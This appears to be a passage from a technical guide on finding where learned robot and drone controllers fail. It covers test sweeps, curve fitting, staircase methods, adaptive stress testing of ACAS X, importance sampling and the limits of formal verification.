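Kim and Sreenath define a crash in a way that a program can apply to every flight. Their simulated quadrotor has crashed if it touches the ground, tilts by more than 60 degrees or strays more than 1 metre from its intended position. These limits suit a drone carrying a payload along a smooth path, but would not suit van Beers and colleagues' drone, which tilted by more than 60 degrees in normal flying.

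Under this rule, a stable drone 1.1 metres off course also counts as the same failure as one that is tumbling. A tester who records which limit the drone broke first can draw a separate curve for each kind of failure. Those curves may have different transition points, and the transition point for loss of control usually matters more.

An agent may also decide not to continue, for example by landing when the wind rises. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) treats this decision separately from the agent's ability in tests of simulated self-driving cars. In one test, a car has to pass between two parked cars, and the gap narrows with each version until they block the road. For each width, the paper measures commitment, the probability that the agent attempts the passage, and competence, the probability that it gets through without contact. If commitment exceeds competence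 at some width, the car drives into gaps of that width more often than it gets through them cleanly.

A single combined score can hide the transition. The usual driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions. On the blocked widths, one agent that made contact and pushed through averaged 52.2, while the agents that stopped averaged about 38 to 41. A drone test has the same problem if it rewards distance flown and deducts only a little for damage. Counting completed flights, safe refusals and losses separately is safer.

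It also helps to record how far each flight got, because two controllers may both fail 69 courses out of 100, one at the first sharp turn and the other just before the finish. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, divide a robot arm's task into stages, such as grasping and placing, and record the stage at which each run failed. On a drone course, the equivalent is the number of waypoints passed.

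### Placing the test flights

A sweep should vary one condition and hold the rest constant. The tester should measure how severe the condition was in each flight rather than rely on the setting, since a fan set to 10 m/s may produce 8 m/s at the drone. Bulat and colleagues measure every corridor after building it, and judge a gap in oncoming traffic from the cars that actually drove past.

They also include corridors that no car could fit through, so that an agent that always drives on cannot score well. They decide which corridors are passable from the geometry, not from the performance of an expert driving program. In one scenario, the expert hit the obstacle in every run, although every version left enough room to pass. A drone tester who used a classical controller to decide which winds are flyable could similarly judge some flyable winds to be unflyable.

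The sweep can start with a few widely spaced severities. Once these show roughly where the success rate falls, most of the remaining flights belong there. If the steepness of the curve is known, a flight at a severity where 99% succeed gives only about 4% as much information about the transition point as a flight at the transition itself. When all the flights are close to the transition, the 95% margin of error is roughly

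margin of error ≈ 0.9 × transition width ÷ √(number of flights)

If the transition is 23 percentage points of thrust loss wide, 100 flights give an estimate of its location with a margin of about 2 points either way, and 25 flights give a margin of about 4. To estimate the width as well, the tester needs flights on both sides of the transition. Severities with success rates of around 80% and 20% are good choices.

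### Fitting a curve to the success rates

The logistic curve is the usual choice for pass-or-fail results:

S(w) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((w − w₅₀) ÷ s))

Here w₅₀ is the transition point and s sets the steepness. The transition width is 2 × ln 9 × s, or about 4.39 × s. The curve becomes a straight line when the success rate is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures:

log-odds at severity w = (w₅₀ − w) ÷ s

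The weakened-rotor results of Zhou and colleagues illustrate the fit. The controller trained only on a healthy drone succeeded on 69% of courses at a 30% thrust loss and on 11% at 45%. The log-odds are 0.80 and −2.09, a fall of 2.89 over 15 points of thrust loss, so s is 15 ÷ 2.89 = 5.19. The transition point is 30 + 0.80 × 5.19, or about 34%, and the width is about 23 points. The second row below applies the same steps to the randomized controller, which succeeded on 96% of courses at a 45% loss and on 31% at 60%. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals based on 100 courses per level.

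| Controller | Transition point (thrust loss) | Transition width |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a healthy drone | 34% (32 to 36%) | 23 points (18 to 31) |
| Trained with randomization | 57% (55 to 59%) | 17 points (13 to 23) |

The transition points clearly differ, but the widths may not, because their intervals overlap. On these figures, randomization moved the drop by about 23 points of thrust loss.

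A two-parameter curve can always fit two success rates exactly, so the fit is not evidence that the curve has the right shape. The healthy-drone controller's curve can be checked against one independent result. It predicts a 0.7% success rate at a 60% loss, where the controller failed all 100 courses. No such check is available for the randomized controller beyond a 60% loss.

The 96% figure is also only a lower limit. If the true figure at 45% were 99%, the transition point would move only from 57 to 58%, but the width would shrink from 17 points to 12. Estimates of the width depend heavily on rates near 0 and 100%, where a few flights make a large difference.

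Chance also affects the middle of the curve. A result of 31 successes in 100 trials has a 95% interval of about 23 to 41%, calculated with the Wilson formula, a standard method that remains reasonable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. Tests on real hardware usually have fewer trials. Chen and colleagues report that their robot arm succeeded in 84.4% of 90 real runs under familiar conditions, compared with 81.1% for a competing training method. The interval around 84.4% is about 76 to 90%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

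The courses themselves also widen the curve. Zhou and colleagues' 100 courses were random, and some presumably had sharper turns that needed more thrust. If the limits of the individual courses follow a bell curve, and so does the scatter on each course, the widths combine as

pooled width² = width on one course² + width due to differences between courses²

A pooled width of 23 points could therefore come from courses that each have a width of 10 points, with differences between their limits contributing 21 points.

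Bulat and colleagues fit a curve only when the results justify one. If every run fails on one side of some severity and every run succeeds on the other, they report the two neighbouring test levels as a bracket and place the boundary midway between them. If the success rate never crosses 50% in the tested range, they report no boundary. Otherwise they fit a logistic curve and estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the recorded runs at each level, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times to see how much the fit varies.

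A logistic curve also assumes that performance only gets worse as severity increases. Kim and Sreenath found an exception when they varied the inertia of a simulated walking figure in steps of a tenth of its normal value. One of their controllers did better at 0.5 times normal than at 0.6, probably because its training had concentrated on the hardest cases. A tester should plot the raw rates before fitting a curve, and fit separate curves for too little and too much of a quantity such as mass.

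### Bisection and staircases

Bisection is the fastest search when repeated flights at the same severity always have the same outcome. The tester starts with a severity at which the drone succeeds and one at which it fails, tries the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the change from success to failure. Six flights narrow a range of 0 to 60% thrust loss to less than one percentage point.

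When outcomes vary, one unlucky flight can make bisection search the wrong range. The healthy-drone controller fails 31% of the time at the first midpoint, a 30% loss. After a failure there, bisection would search only below 30% and never find the transition at 34%. Taking the majority result of nine flights at the midpoint still gives the wrong answer about 11% of the time. Wrong answers become more likely as the search nears the transition, where outcomes are least predictable.

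A staircase copes better because it can correct itself. The tester raises the severity by one step after each success and lowers it by one step after each failure. The flights then settle around the transition point, and the average severity at which the direction reversed is an estimate of it. A hypothetical run might go like this:

| Flight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
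| Thrust loss (%) | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The direction reversed at 35, 30, 40, 30 and 35%, which average 34%. A real estimate needs more reversals, and testers normally discard the first few because those depend on where the staircase started.

A simple staircase finds the transition point but gives little information about the transition width. To estimate the width, the tester can run two staircases with different rules. One raises the severity only after two successes in a row and lowers it after any failure. It settles where the chance of two successes in a row is 50%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 71%. The other raises the severity after any success and lowers it only after two failures in a row, so it settles at a success rate of about 29%. On a logistic curve,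 the transition width is about 2.5 times the difference between the severities at which the two staircases settle.

Staircases also have practical drawbacks. Each flight should be independent of the last, but it won't be if the motors heat up or a crash bends the frame. About half of the flights in a simple staircase fail, which is fine in simulation but expensive with real aircraft. Outdoors, a tester can stop well short of a crash by counting a breach of an error limit or a takeover by the safety pilot as the failure.

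### Telling a step from a smooth curve

A sudden change and a steep but smooth one can look identical if the test levels are far apart. A tester can fit both a step and a logistic curve to the same flights and calculate how probable the results are under each. Suppose a drone flies one course 20 times at each of five thrust losses (30, 32, 34, 36 and 38%) and succeeds 20, 19, 10, 1 and 0 times. The best-fitting step has a success rate of 97.5% up to 32% and 18% from 34% onwards. The best-fitting logistic curve has its transition point at 34% and a width of 2.9 points. The results are more than 80,000 times as probable under the logistic curve, mainly because a step fits the ten successes at 34% poorly.

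But a true step would produce much the same counts if the actual thrust loss varied from flight to flight with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which is another reason to measure it on every flight. If the counts had been 20, 20, 0, 0 and 0, the two models would fit equally well. The tester could then say only that most of the drop occurs between 32 and 34%, because even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true success rate of 84%.

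Zhou and colleagues' success rates of 69% at a 30% thrust loss and 11% at a 45% loss rule out one sharp limit shared by all the courses. Each course could still have its own sharp limit, below a 30% loss for 31 courses, between 30 and 45% for 58, and between 45 and 60% for 11. To find out, the team would have to fly each course many times at the same thrust loss, with small changes to the starting position. Nearly all the flights on a course will have the same result if its limit is sharp, whereas a gradual decline will produce mixed results on some courses.

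### Several conditions at once

A drone may cope with a strong wind or a weak rotor but not with both. The failure boundary extends the transition point to such combinations. For two conditions x and y, the tester can fit

log-odds of success = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y + b₃xy

and find the line on which the log-odds are zero, where success and failure are equally likely. The last term allows one condition to change the effect of the other. More conditions need more terms, and the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large for an even sweep. Ten levels of each of eight conditions would need 100 million tests.

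*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) used boundary-focused sampling to reduce that number for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The eight conditions included the object's mass, its friction and the number of obstacles. In the first stage, the arm made 10,000 attempts spread evenly over all the conditions, and 33.3% succeeded. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten parts and kept the parts with success rates between 30 and 70%. In the second stage, the arm made another 10,000 attempts within the remaining ranges, with extra ones for heavy, slippery objects, and 63.9% succeeded.

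From all 20,000 attempts, Kim derived a boundary for friction and mass:

friction needed for 50% success = (1.469 + 0.419 × mass in kg) ÷ (3.691 − 1.400 × mass in kg)

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of 0.43. For a 1-kilogram object, Kim's text gives 0.62, but the equation gives 0.82. The equation gives 0.62 for an object of about 0.64 kilograms. Above about 1.4 kilograms, the equation gives a required coefficient higher than 1.2, the highest value tested.

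A separate threshold for each condition would have hidden most of this. With the other conditions averaged out, the transition point for friction was 0.49, with a fairly narrow interval (0.45 to 0.55). For mass it was 0.42 kilograms (0.10 to 0.75). The mass limit is so uncertain largely because it depends on friction. Similarly, a drone's wind limit may mean little unless the tester also states its payload and battery charge.

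The evidence that the second stage helped is modest. The score of a model that predicts failures from the conditions rose from 0.754 to 0.780, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But the model also had twice as much data, and Kim did not compare it with one given another 10,000 evenly spread attempts instead. By Kim's measure, the second stage covered 31.1% of the boundary zone, less than the 40% or so expected from even sampling within the narrowed ranges. Choosing the ranges one condition at a time ignores combinations of conditions, so it can keep many cases that are clear successes or clear failures.

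The controller that Kim mapped was also scripted, not learned. In a separate test, seven learned models failed all 68 scenarios, so there was no boundary between success and failure to find. One of these models had succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in a different simulator. The two tests used different objects and scenes as well as different physics and graphics, so the change of simulator may not be the only cause of the failures. Still, a failure boundary found in one simulator may not apply in another, or to a real aircraft.

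More refined methods choose each test based on the results of all earlier ones. They often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the failure probability at every untested combination and how uncertain that estimate is. The model relies on nearby combinations having similar outcomes. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) used a Gaussian process to find the boundary for a simulated car approaching a traffic jam.

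Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, give a mathematical argument for testing where the outcome is hardest to predict. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which for a failure probability p is

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

(They use natural logarithms, which changes only the units.) Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.5 bits at 11% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A search that earns a reward for entropy is therefore drawn to the failure boundary. With a Gaussian process, the number of tests needed to locate the boundary to within a distance ε is at most

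number of tests ≤ C × γ × log(number of tests) ÷ ε²

where C is a constant and γ is the most that this number of tests could reveal about the function. Halving the permitted error therefore takes at least about four times as many tests under this bound. The value of γ usually rises steeply with the number of conditions, so the bound is most useful when there are few.

The proof assumes that the failure probability changes smoothly and that the model estimates it correctly. The first assumption is less plausible at an abrupt boundary, where results on one side give little information about the other. Entropy also stays at 1 bit wherever the true failure probability is 50%, however often the tester returns to that point, so a practical search has to consider how precisely the probability at each point is already known. The reward that Sagar and colleagues actually used contained no entropy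 term, but favoured failures close to known examples and penalised repetition. In tests on three simulated robot-arm tasks, their method identified which of two cases was the failure about 81% of the time, which supports the method as a whole but does not test the bound.

A search can also look for the boundary directly. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search that starts with two nearby driving states from which a self-driving car succeeds, and alters them until the car succeeds from one and fails from the other. This pair brackets the boundary in a space of many dimensions. If repeated runs confirm both outcomes, the distance between the two states is an upper limit on the transition's width at that place.

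Some boundaries separate different kinds of behaviour rather than success from failure. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) searches for these boundaries with as few simulations as possible, then groups the scenarios by type of performance. The robot arm in *ROBOGATE* mostly ran out of time with slippery objects and mostly hit obstacles with high-friction ones. The type of failure matters because a drone's overall success rate could stay level while its failures change from missed waypoints to loss of control.

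### Measures that change before the success rate does

A success rate of 100% doesn't show how close the limit is. Measurements made during successful flights can help estimate it with far fewer crashes. A tester should record these measurements at every severity and check whether they change before the success rate starts to fall.

Control use is the most direct of these measures, but the level that indicates danger differs between controllers. In Zhou and colleagues' extra-weight tests, the controllers trained for 260 and 330 grams spent 82 and 87% of the flight above four-fifths throttle at the heaviest mass they could manage, while the randomized controller still completed the turn when it spent 99% of the flight above that level. A rise in control use should prompt closer testing, but a fixed alarm level would have missed some crashes or stopped some safe flights.

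A tester can estimate how well the controller damps its own corrections by comparing the size of successive swings after a disturbance. If each swing is half the size of the last, the motion takes between three and four swings to fall to a tenth of its original size. If each is 90% of the last, it takes about 22. At 100%, the oscillation never dies out. In Kim and Sreenath's payload test, the controller trained with domain randomization drifted and oscillated, most clearly while hovering, and crashed on some flights. They did not test whether the oscillation could have predicted which flights would crash.

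Recovery time is how long the aircraft takes to settle after a standard push. In the simple saturation model used earlier, recovery time hardly changes until the push drives the actuator to its limit. The table gives the number of seconds a deviation takes to fall to a tenth of the push that caused it.

| Disturbance d | After a push of 0.15 | After a push of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
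| 6 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 7.5 | 0.26 | control lost |
| 8 | 0.68 | control lost |

The small push gives almost no warning until d = 8, very close to the limit of 8.33. The larger push gives a warning by d = 7, but it itself causes a loss of control at d = 7.5. A tester should therefore start with small pushes and increase them only while recovery remains quick.

The worst-tenth error is the average error of the worst 10% of flights. Suppose 90 out of 100 flights have an error of 0.5 metres and the other ten have an error of 1 metre. If a stronger wind raises the error of those ten to 3 metres and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall average rises only from 0.55 to 0.75 metres, while the worst-tenth error triples. Crashed flights have to stay in the calculation, for example with the error set to the failure limit. Otherwise the worst-tenth error may improve when the worst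 flights start to crash. The measure also needs a fair number of flights, since the worst tenth of 20 flights is only two flights.

None of these measures is sure to warn of a failure at the edge of a controller's training data. A team can check them by setting the alarm levels using some flights and then counting missed failures and false alarms on others, preferably flights with a different kind of disturbance.

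### Differences between training runs

Two agents trained with the same code and settings can have different transition points. Training starts from random parameters and uses random simulated flights, so each run produces a somewhat different network. Because training corrects mistakes only in familiar conditions, the networks may behave very similarly there but differ elsewhere.

Flying one agent more times doesn't show how much the transition point varies between training runs. Suppose five training runs produce agents with transition points at thrust losses of 28, 31, 34, 37 and 40%. The average is 34%, with a 95% interval of about 28 to 40%, even if the team has measured each agent perfectly. A tester who flew only one of them 100 times might report a margin of error of 2 points, which would be correct for that agent but much too small for the training method. With 500 flights available,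 the team would learn far more about the method by flying five agents 100 times each than by flying one agent 500 times.

The range for a single new agent is even wider. If transition points follow a bell curve, these five results suggest that a sixth agent's transition point could fall anywhere from about 20 to 48%. A team that retrains an agent after testing it therefore can't assume that the old limit still applies. If the team deploys the tested agent with its parameters fixed, that agent's own curve is the relevant one.

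The team should also fit a curve to each agent separately before averaging, because pooling agents widens the curve just as pooling courses does. Kim and Sreenath ran each setting of their walking-figure tests with five random seeds and reported averages with 95% intervals. Using five seeds is better than relying on one run, but an average curve does not show how steeply each agent's performance fell.

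Further training can change the boundary in ways that a success rate does not show. Bulat and colleagues tested a navigation agent for a simulated warehouse robot, which had to pass through gaps of various widths. The original agent stopped at blocked gaps in one of three sets of tests. Two versions with extra training got through more passable gaps without contact, but never stopped at blocked ones.

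## How to search for failures that random tests miss

A sweep finds failures only in the conditions that the tester chose to vary. To cover the others, testers often fly an agent through many randomly generated conditions in simulation and count the failures. A count of zero proves less than it seems to. If each flight fails with probability p, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so at 95% confidence

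highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of flights without a failure

After 300 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 flights without a failure. For failures as rare as one in a billion, random sampling may take billions of simulations (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

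The calculation also holds only for the mix of conditions the simulator generates. Suppose an agent always crashes when a position error coincides with a strong gust, which happens in 1 of 10,000 simulated flights. A test of 300 flights has a 97% chance of missing the problem. In a city where the combination is a hundred times as common, the agent would crash about once every 100 flights. If the simulator never produces position errors, even 300,000 flights will not reveal the problem.

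### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to make the system under test fail by controlling the disturbances in a simulator. The adversaries described earlier could use any disturbance within a fixed limit, but this agent's reward penalizes unlikely disturbances more than likely ones, so the agent looks for the most probable route to a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the simulated flight as a series of decisions. At each time step, the search agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft. The simulator moves the flight forward one step, including the tested system's response. It then returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, a measure of how far the flight is from failing. The rewards are

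during the flight: log(probability of the disturbance)

at the end: R if the flight failed, or −(miss distance) if it did not

The miss distance helps the search agent improve before it has found any failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward.

The failure bonus R has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than a close call. Suppose one sequence of disturbances causes a failure, but its log-probabilities add up to −140. A likelier sequence, with a sum of −10, ends without a failure at a miss distance of 110, which is subtracted to give a total of −120. With R = 0 the search agent would choose the close call, and with R = 1,000 it would choose the failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020)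 gets the same effect by subtracting a large constant from the score of every flight that ends without a failure.

### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X was being developed to replace TCAS, the system already in use. It takes its advice from numerical tables, not a neural network, but testing it posed a similar problem. Failures were very rare, and the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see.

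The search agent therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same series of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying it. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of past choices and picks the next one with the highest score:

score = average total reward after this choice + c × √(ln(visits to this point) ÷ times this choice was tried)

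The second term favours choices the search has rarely tried. Lee and colleagues set c to 100, so at a point visited 1,000 times, the term is about 263 for a choice tried once and 26 for one tried 100 times.

A near-collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search started from 100 two-aircraft situations based on US radar data and found near-collisions in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to an advisory, so the aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other. Other cases involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who at first did the opposite of what the system advised.

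The search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft situations. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting instructions and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

The search steered each encounter towards a near-collision, so these percentages are not failure rates. In nearly six million encounters drawn at random from the radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had about one near-collision per 5,700 encounters. Random sampling found no near-collisions when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time as the search.

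They also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators with the same seeds, and rewarded the search agent when one system failed and the other did not. They searched 2,700 starting situations for failures of ACAS X alone and 2,700 for failures of TCAS alone, and kept the ten best sequences from each situation. ACAS X alone failed in 28 sequences from 10 situations, and TCAS alone failed in 39 sequences from 22 situations. Comparing the number of situations is fairer, because sequences from the same situation may be variants of one failure. Some of the ACAS X failures arose because it alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

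A team that has retrained a flight agent could use this differential method to search for negative flips, which are cases that the old version handles and the new one fails. Replaying the old version's test flights would catch only the flips that occur in those flights.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied adaptive stress testing to software that computes an airliner's route from its waypoints. A failure was a turn whose stated length did not match its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs each, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures and random sampling found 5. Random sampling from a database of real routes found none. But many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from each other, so the count is a poor measure of how many separate faults there were.

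The search in that experiment also depended heavily on the miss distance. For roughly the first 500 runs, it behaved much like random sampling, and Moss and colleagues suggest that the miss distance was a noisy measure of how close a failure was. This problem is likely to be worse for abrupt failures. In the saturation model, tracking error barely changes until just before control is lost, so it would provide almost no information for guiding a search towards a failure. Unused control authority or recovery time would probably be a better guide.

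### Searches on learned flight agents

Few published studies apply adaptive stress testing to learned flight agents, though closely related methods are now common. In a small example from Koren and colleagues, the tested system is a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, and the search agent pushes the cart at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* applies a deep-learning version of the method to a prototype of ACAS X for small drones.

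*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) uses an example closer to a learned flight agent, a simulated F-16 that has to avoid the ground, starting at around 1,500 feet with its nose typically 36 degrees down. An existing controller could not keep the aircraft safe across the full range of starting conditions, so the paper adds a neural network that acts only below a certain altitude. The method looks for starting altitudes, attitudes and rates of turn that cause failures, and repairs them by adjusting the network's parameters and the altitude threshold, about 1,800 values in total.

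In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a learned landing controller first trains against random disturbances. It then trains in alternation with a second agent, the adversary, which searches for disturbances that disrupt the controller. In preliminary tests with a simplified lander, the adversary found weaknesses that the random disturbances had missed. According to the paper, this is because randomized training usually draws each disturbance independently, whereas real disturbances are often linked in space and time.

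The same assumption can distort adaptive stress testing. Suppose the disturbance model picks the wind direction independently at each step, with an equal chance of left or right. Twenty steps of wind from the left then have a probability of about one in a million. Real wind often blows from one side for much longer than that, so the search would pass over an ordinary crosswind as extremely unlikely. The simulator's state therefore has to include the current wind, so that the next step's wind can depend on it.

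Searching for failures is harder with many aircraft. In *Revealing Safety-Critical Scenarios for UTM via Transformer* (2026), a learned tester searches for ways to destabilise a drone traffic-management system. At each step it observes the recent history of every drone, then chooses one drone and one type of disturbance. With 20 drones and five types of disturbance, there would be 100 choices per step and 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten steps, far too many for random tests to cover.

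Simulation time often limits the search, so some methods first use a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the outcome of a test. The surrogate in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) predicts how close a drone will come to obstacles, and the full simulator then runs only the layouts that seem most likely to cause a failure. Compared with the entrants in three annual drone-testing competitions, the method ranked first for 2024 and 2025 and second for 2026. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead chooses what to test first using knowledge of what makes a task difficult. On four benchmarks, this cut testing effort by more than half compared with random tests.

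Testers often train surrogate models on failures recorded while the agent was still training, and the finished agent may no longer fail in those cases. Some testers also start their searches from known failures and count those failures again as discoveries. *DreamTest* (2026) avoids both errors by rerunning every candidate on the final agent and counting only new failures. Published failure counts are hard to compare unless the testers took both steps.

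People can also find dangerous combinations by reasoning about the task. *RL-STPA* (2026) applies a structured hazard analysis to a learned drone agent. Analysts list the ways a command could be unsafe, such as failing to avoid an obstacle or swerving when there isn't one, then test scenarios where those errors might occur. With one tree and medium wind, the agent's success rate fell to 55%. Random tests would easily have found such a common failure, but only if someone had thought to include both trees and wind in the simulator.

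### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

A search for the most likely failure does not show how often the agent will fail. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) explain that adaptive stress testing returns the peak of the distribution of failures, not the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 other failure sequences each have half that probability. The total failure probability is then about 1 in 2,000, or about 500 times the probability of the sequence the search returned.

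Importance sampling estimates the total with far fewer flights than ordinary random sampling. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ N) × sum over failed flights of p ÷ q

Here N is the number of simulated flights, p is the probability of a flight's disturbances in normal operation, and q is their probability in the altered simulator.

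Suppose severe gusts occur in 1 of 1,000 flights, and a drone crashes in 20% of those flights and never otherwise. Its failure probability is 0.0002, so 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably show no crashes. If the tester puts severe gusts in half of the simulations, about 100 will crash. Each crash is given a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 to correct for the added gusts, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002, with a margin of error of about ±0.00004. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 flights for the same precision.

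The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered simulator leaves out a cause of failure. Suppose the same drone also crashes whenever its position sensor fails, which happens in 1 of 2,000 flights. If the altered simulator never produces that fault, the estimate stays at 0.0002 with the same small margin of error, but the true figure is about 0.0007. Even when the simulator includes every cause, a less likely kind of failure may not appear in the sample, as *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns.

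Long flights are also difficult, because a flight's weight is the product of the weights at every time step. A weight of 0.9 per step becomes about 1 in 38,000 after 100 steps, and a few flights with unusually large weights can dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by training a network to choose disturbances based on the current state. In a test on a pendulum that has to stay upright, the network learned to push it in the direction it was already leaning. The method found failures on both sides, while all 200 ordinary samples shown for comparison were safe.

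Importance sampling improves only slightly on ordinary sampling when failures are fairly common. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates how often a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller leaves a permitted height range. The true probability was about 1.37%. With a million simulated flights, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, and ordinary sampling gave one of 1.43%.

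### What a proof can establish

Formal verification can rule out failures, but only within a mathematical model. For a neural network, a verifier works out which outputs the network can produce from any input in a stated range. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, gives an example from networks trained to compress the ACAS X tables. A verifier can check that the network always gives upward advice when both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below.

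Katz and colleagues published the best-known early proofs of this kind in 2017, for networks with 300 internal units each. Every unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations. Verifiers succeed by ruling out large groups of combinations at once, which gets harder as networks grow. Researchers are still improving verifiers, and eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

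Showing that an aircraft is safe takes both a proof about the network and a model of how the aircraft responds. In the saturation model, the deviation x changes at the rate 2x − push + d, where d is the disturbance. Suppose a verifier has shown that a learned controller pushes back with at least 7.2 when the deviation reaches 1 in either direction. If the disturbance is at most 5 in either direction, the size of the deviation then changes at a rate of at most 2 − 7.2 + 5 = −0.2, so the deviation shrinks. A flight that starts with a deviation smaller than 1 therefore never goes beyond 1, however the disturbance varies within that limit.

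The guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft is somewhat less stable than the model. With an instability of 2.5 instead of 2, the rate at the same point could be +0.3, and the deviation could keep growing. A delay between command and response would also invalidate the proof. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that the aircraft is unsafe, because the property may be true but too hard for the tool to prove.

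*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the limited range of properties that network verifiers can express as current challenges. It points to ARCH-COMP, an annual verification competition with a category for neural controllers combined with a model of the system they control. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) found that researchers usually evaluated proofs about such combined systems on simple benchmarks, and that searching for failures scaled much better. Lee and colleagues note that verification of large systems often relies on simplified models or covers only parts of the system.

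Proof is most practical for a small network with a simple aircraft model and a narrow claim, such as a limit on altitude loss. For a full simulator with detailed aerodynamics, sensors and other traffic, testers usually must rely on search and sampling. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers both approaches, first failure search and probability estimation, then formal methods and monitoring during operation.

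### False failures and empty searches

A search may find errors in the simulator instead of weaknesses in the agent. Suppose simulator errors cause a false crash in 1 of 1,000 situations, and the agent's faults cause a real one in 1 of 10,000. About ten of every eleven simulated crashes would then be false, so a search for the most likely failure would probably find a false one first.

Some of the failures found in simulations of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, may be unlikely or impossible in real flight. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory, which made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft seem more likely than they are. One failure began from positions the aircraft might not have been able to reach. During the system's development, testers flew real aircraft through 279 scripted encounters, partly to update and validate the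 simulation tools.

Replaying each failure in a more detailed simulator rules out many false ones. Moss and colleagues say they would need to run each of their failures on the full flight management system to see how it affects the aircraft. The tester should save the disturbances and not only the random seeds, because the same seeds would produce different disturbances in another simulator. It also helps to repeat the flight with slightly different mass, timing and starting position. A crash that disappears after a 1% change in mass may still be real, but it deserves less priority than one that persists.

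Experts can screen the results before any real flight. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), an automated search of a small-drone system returned 11 candidate failures. One of the researchers and the system's lead software architect reviewed the flight logs for each. They judged seven to be genuine faults in how the system changed between flight modes, which they would then check in real-world tests. They judged an eighth to be a genuine fault in the underlying autopilot.

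Replay and screening cannot recover failures that the first simulator cannot produce. If that simulator lets motors respond instantly, for example, the search will never find a crash caused by motor lag. So the tester also has to run some searches in the more detailed simulator, even if it is slow.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 two-aircraft situations, and they could not tell whether those situations were safe or the search had missed one. Koren and colleagues warn that a search can settle on a poor solution and stop improving. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes how much confidence to place in a search that finds nothing as an open question. Unlike 300 random flights without a failure, such a search puts no statistical limit on the failure rate, so a tester needs both random flights and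 searches.

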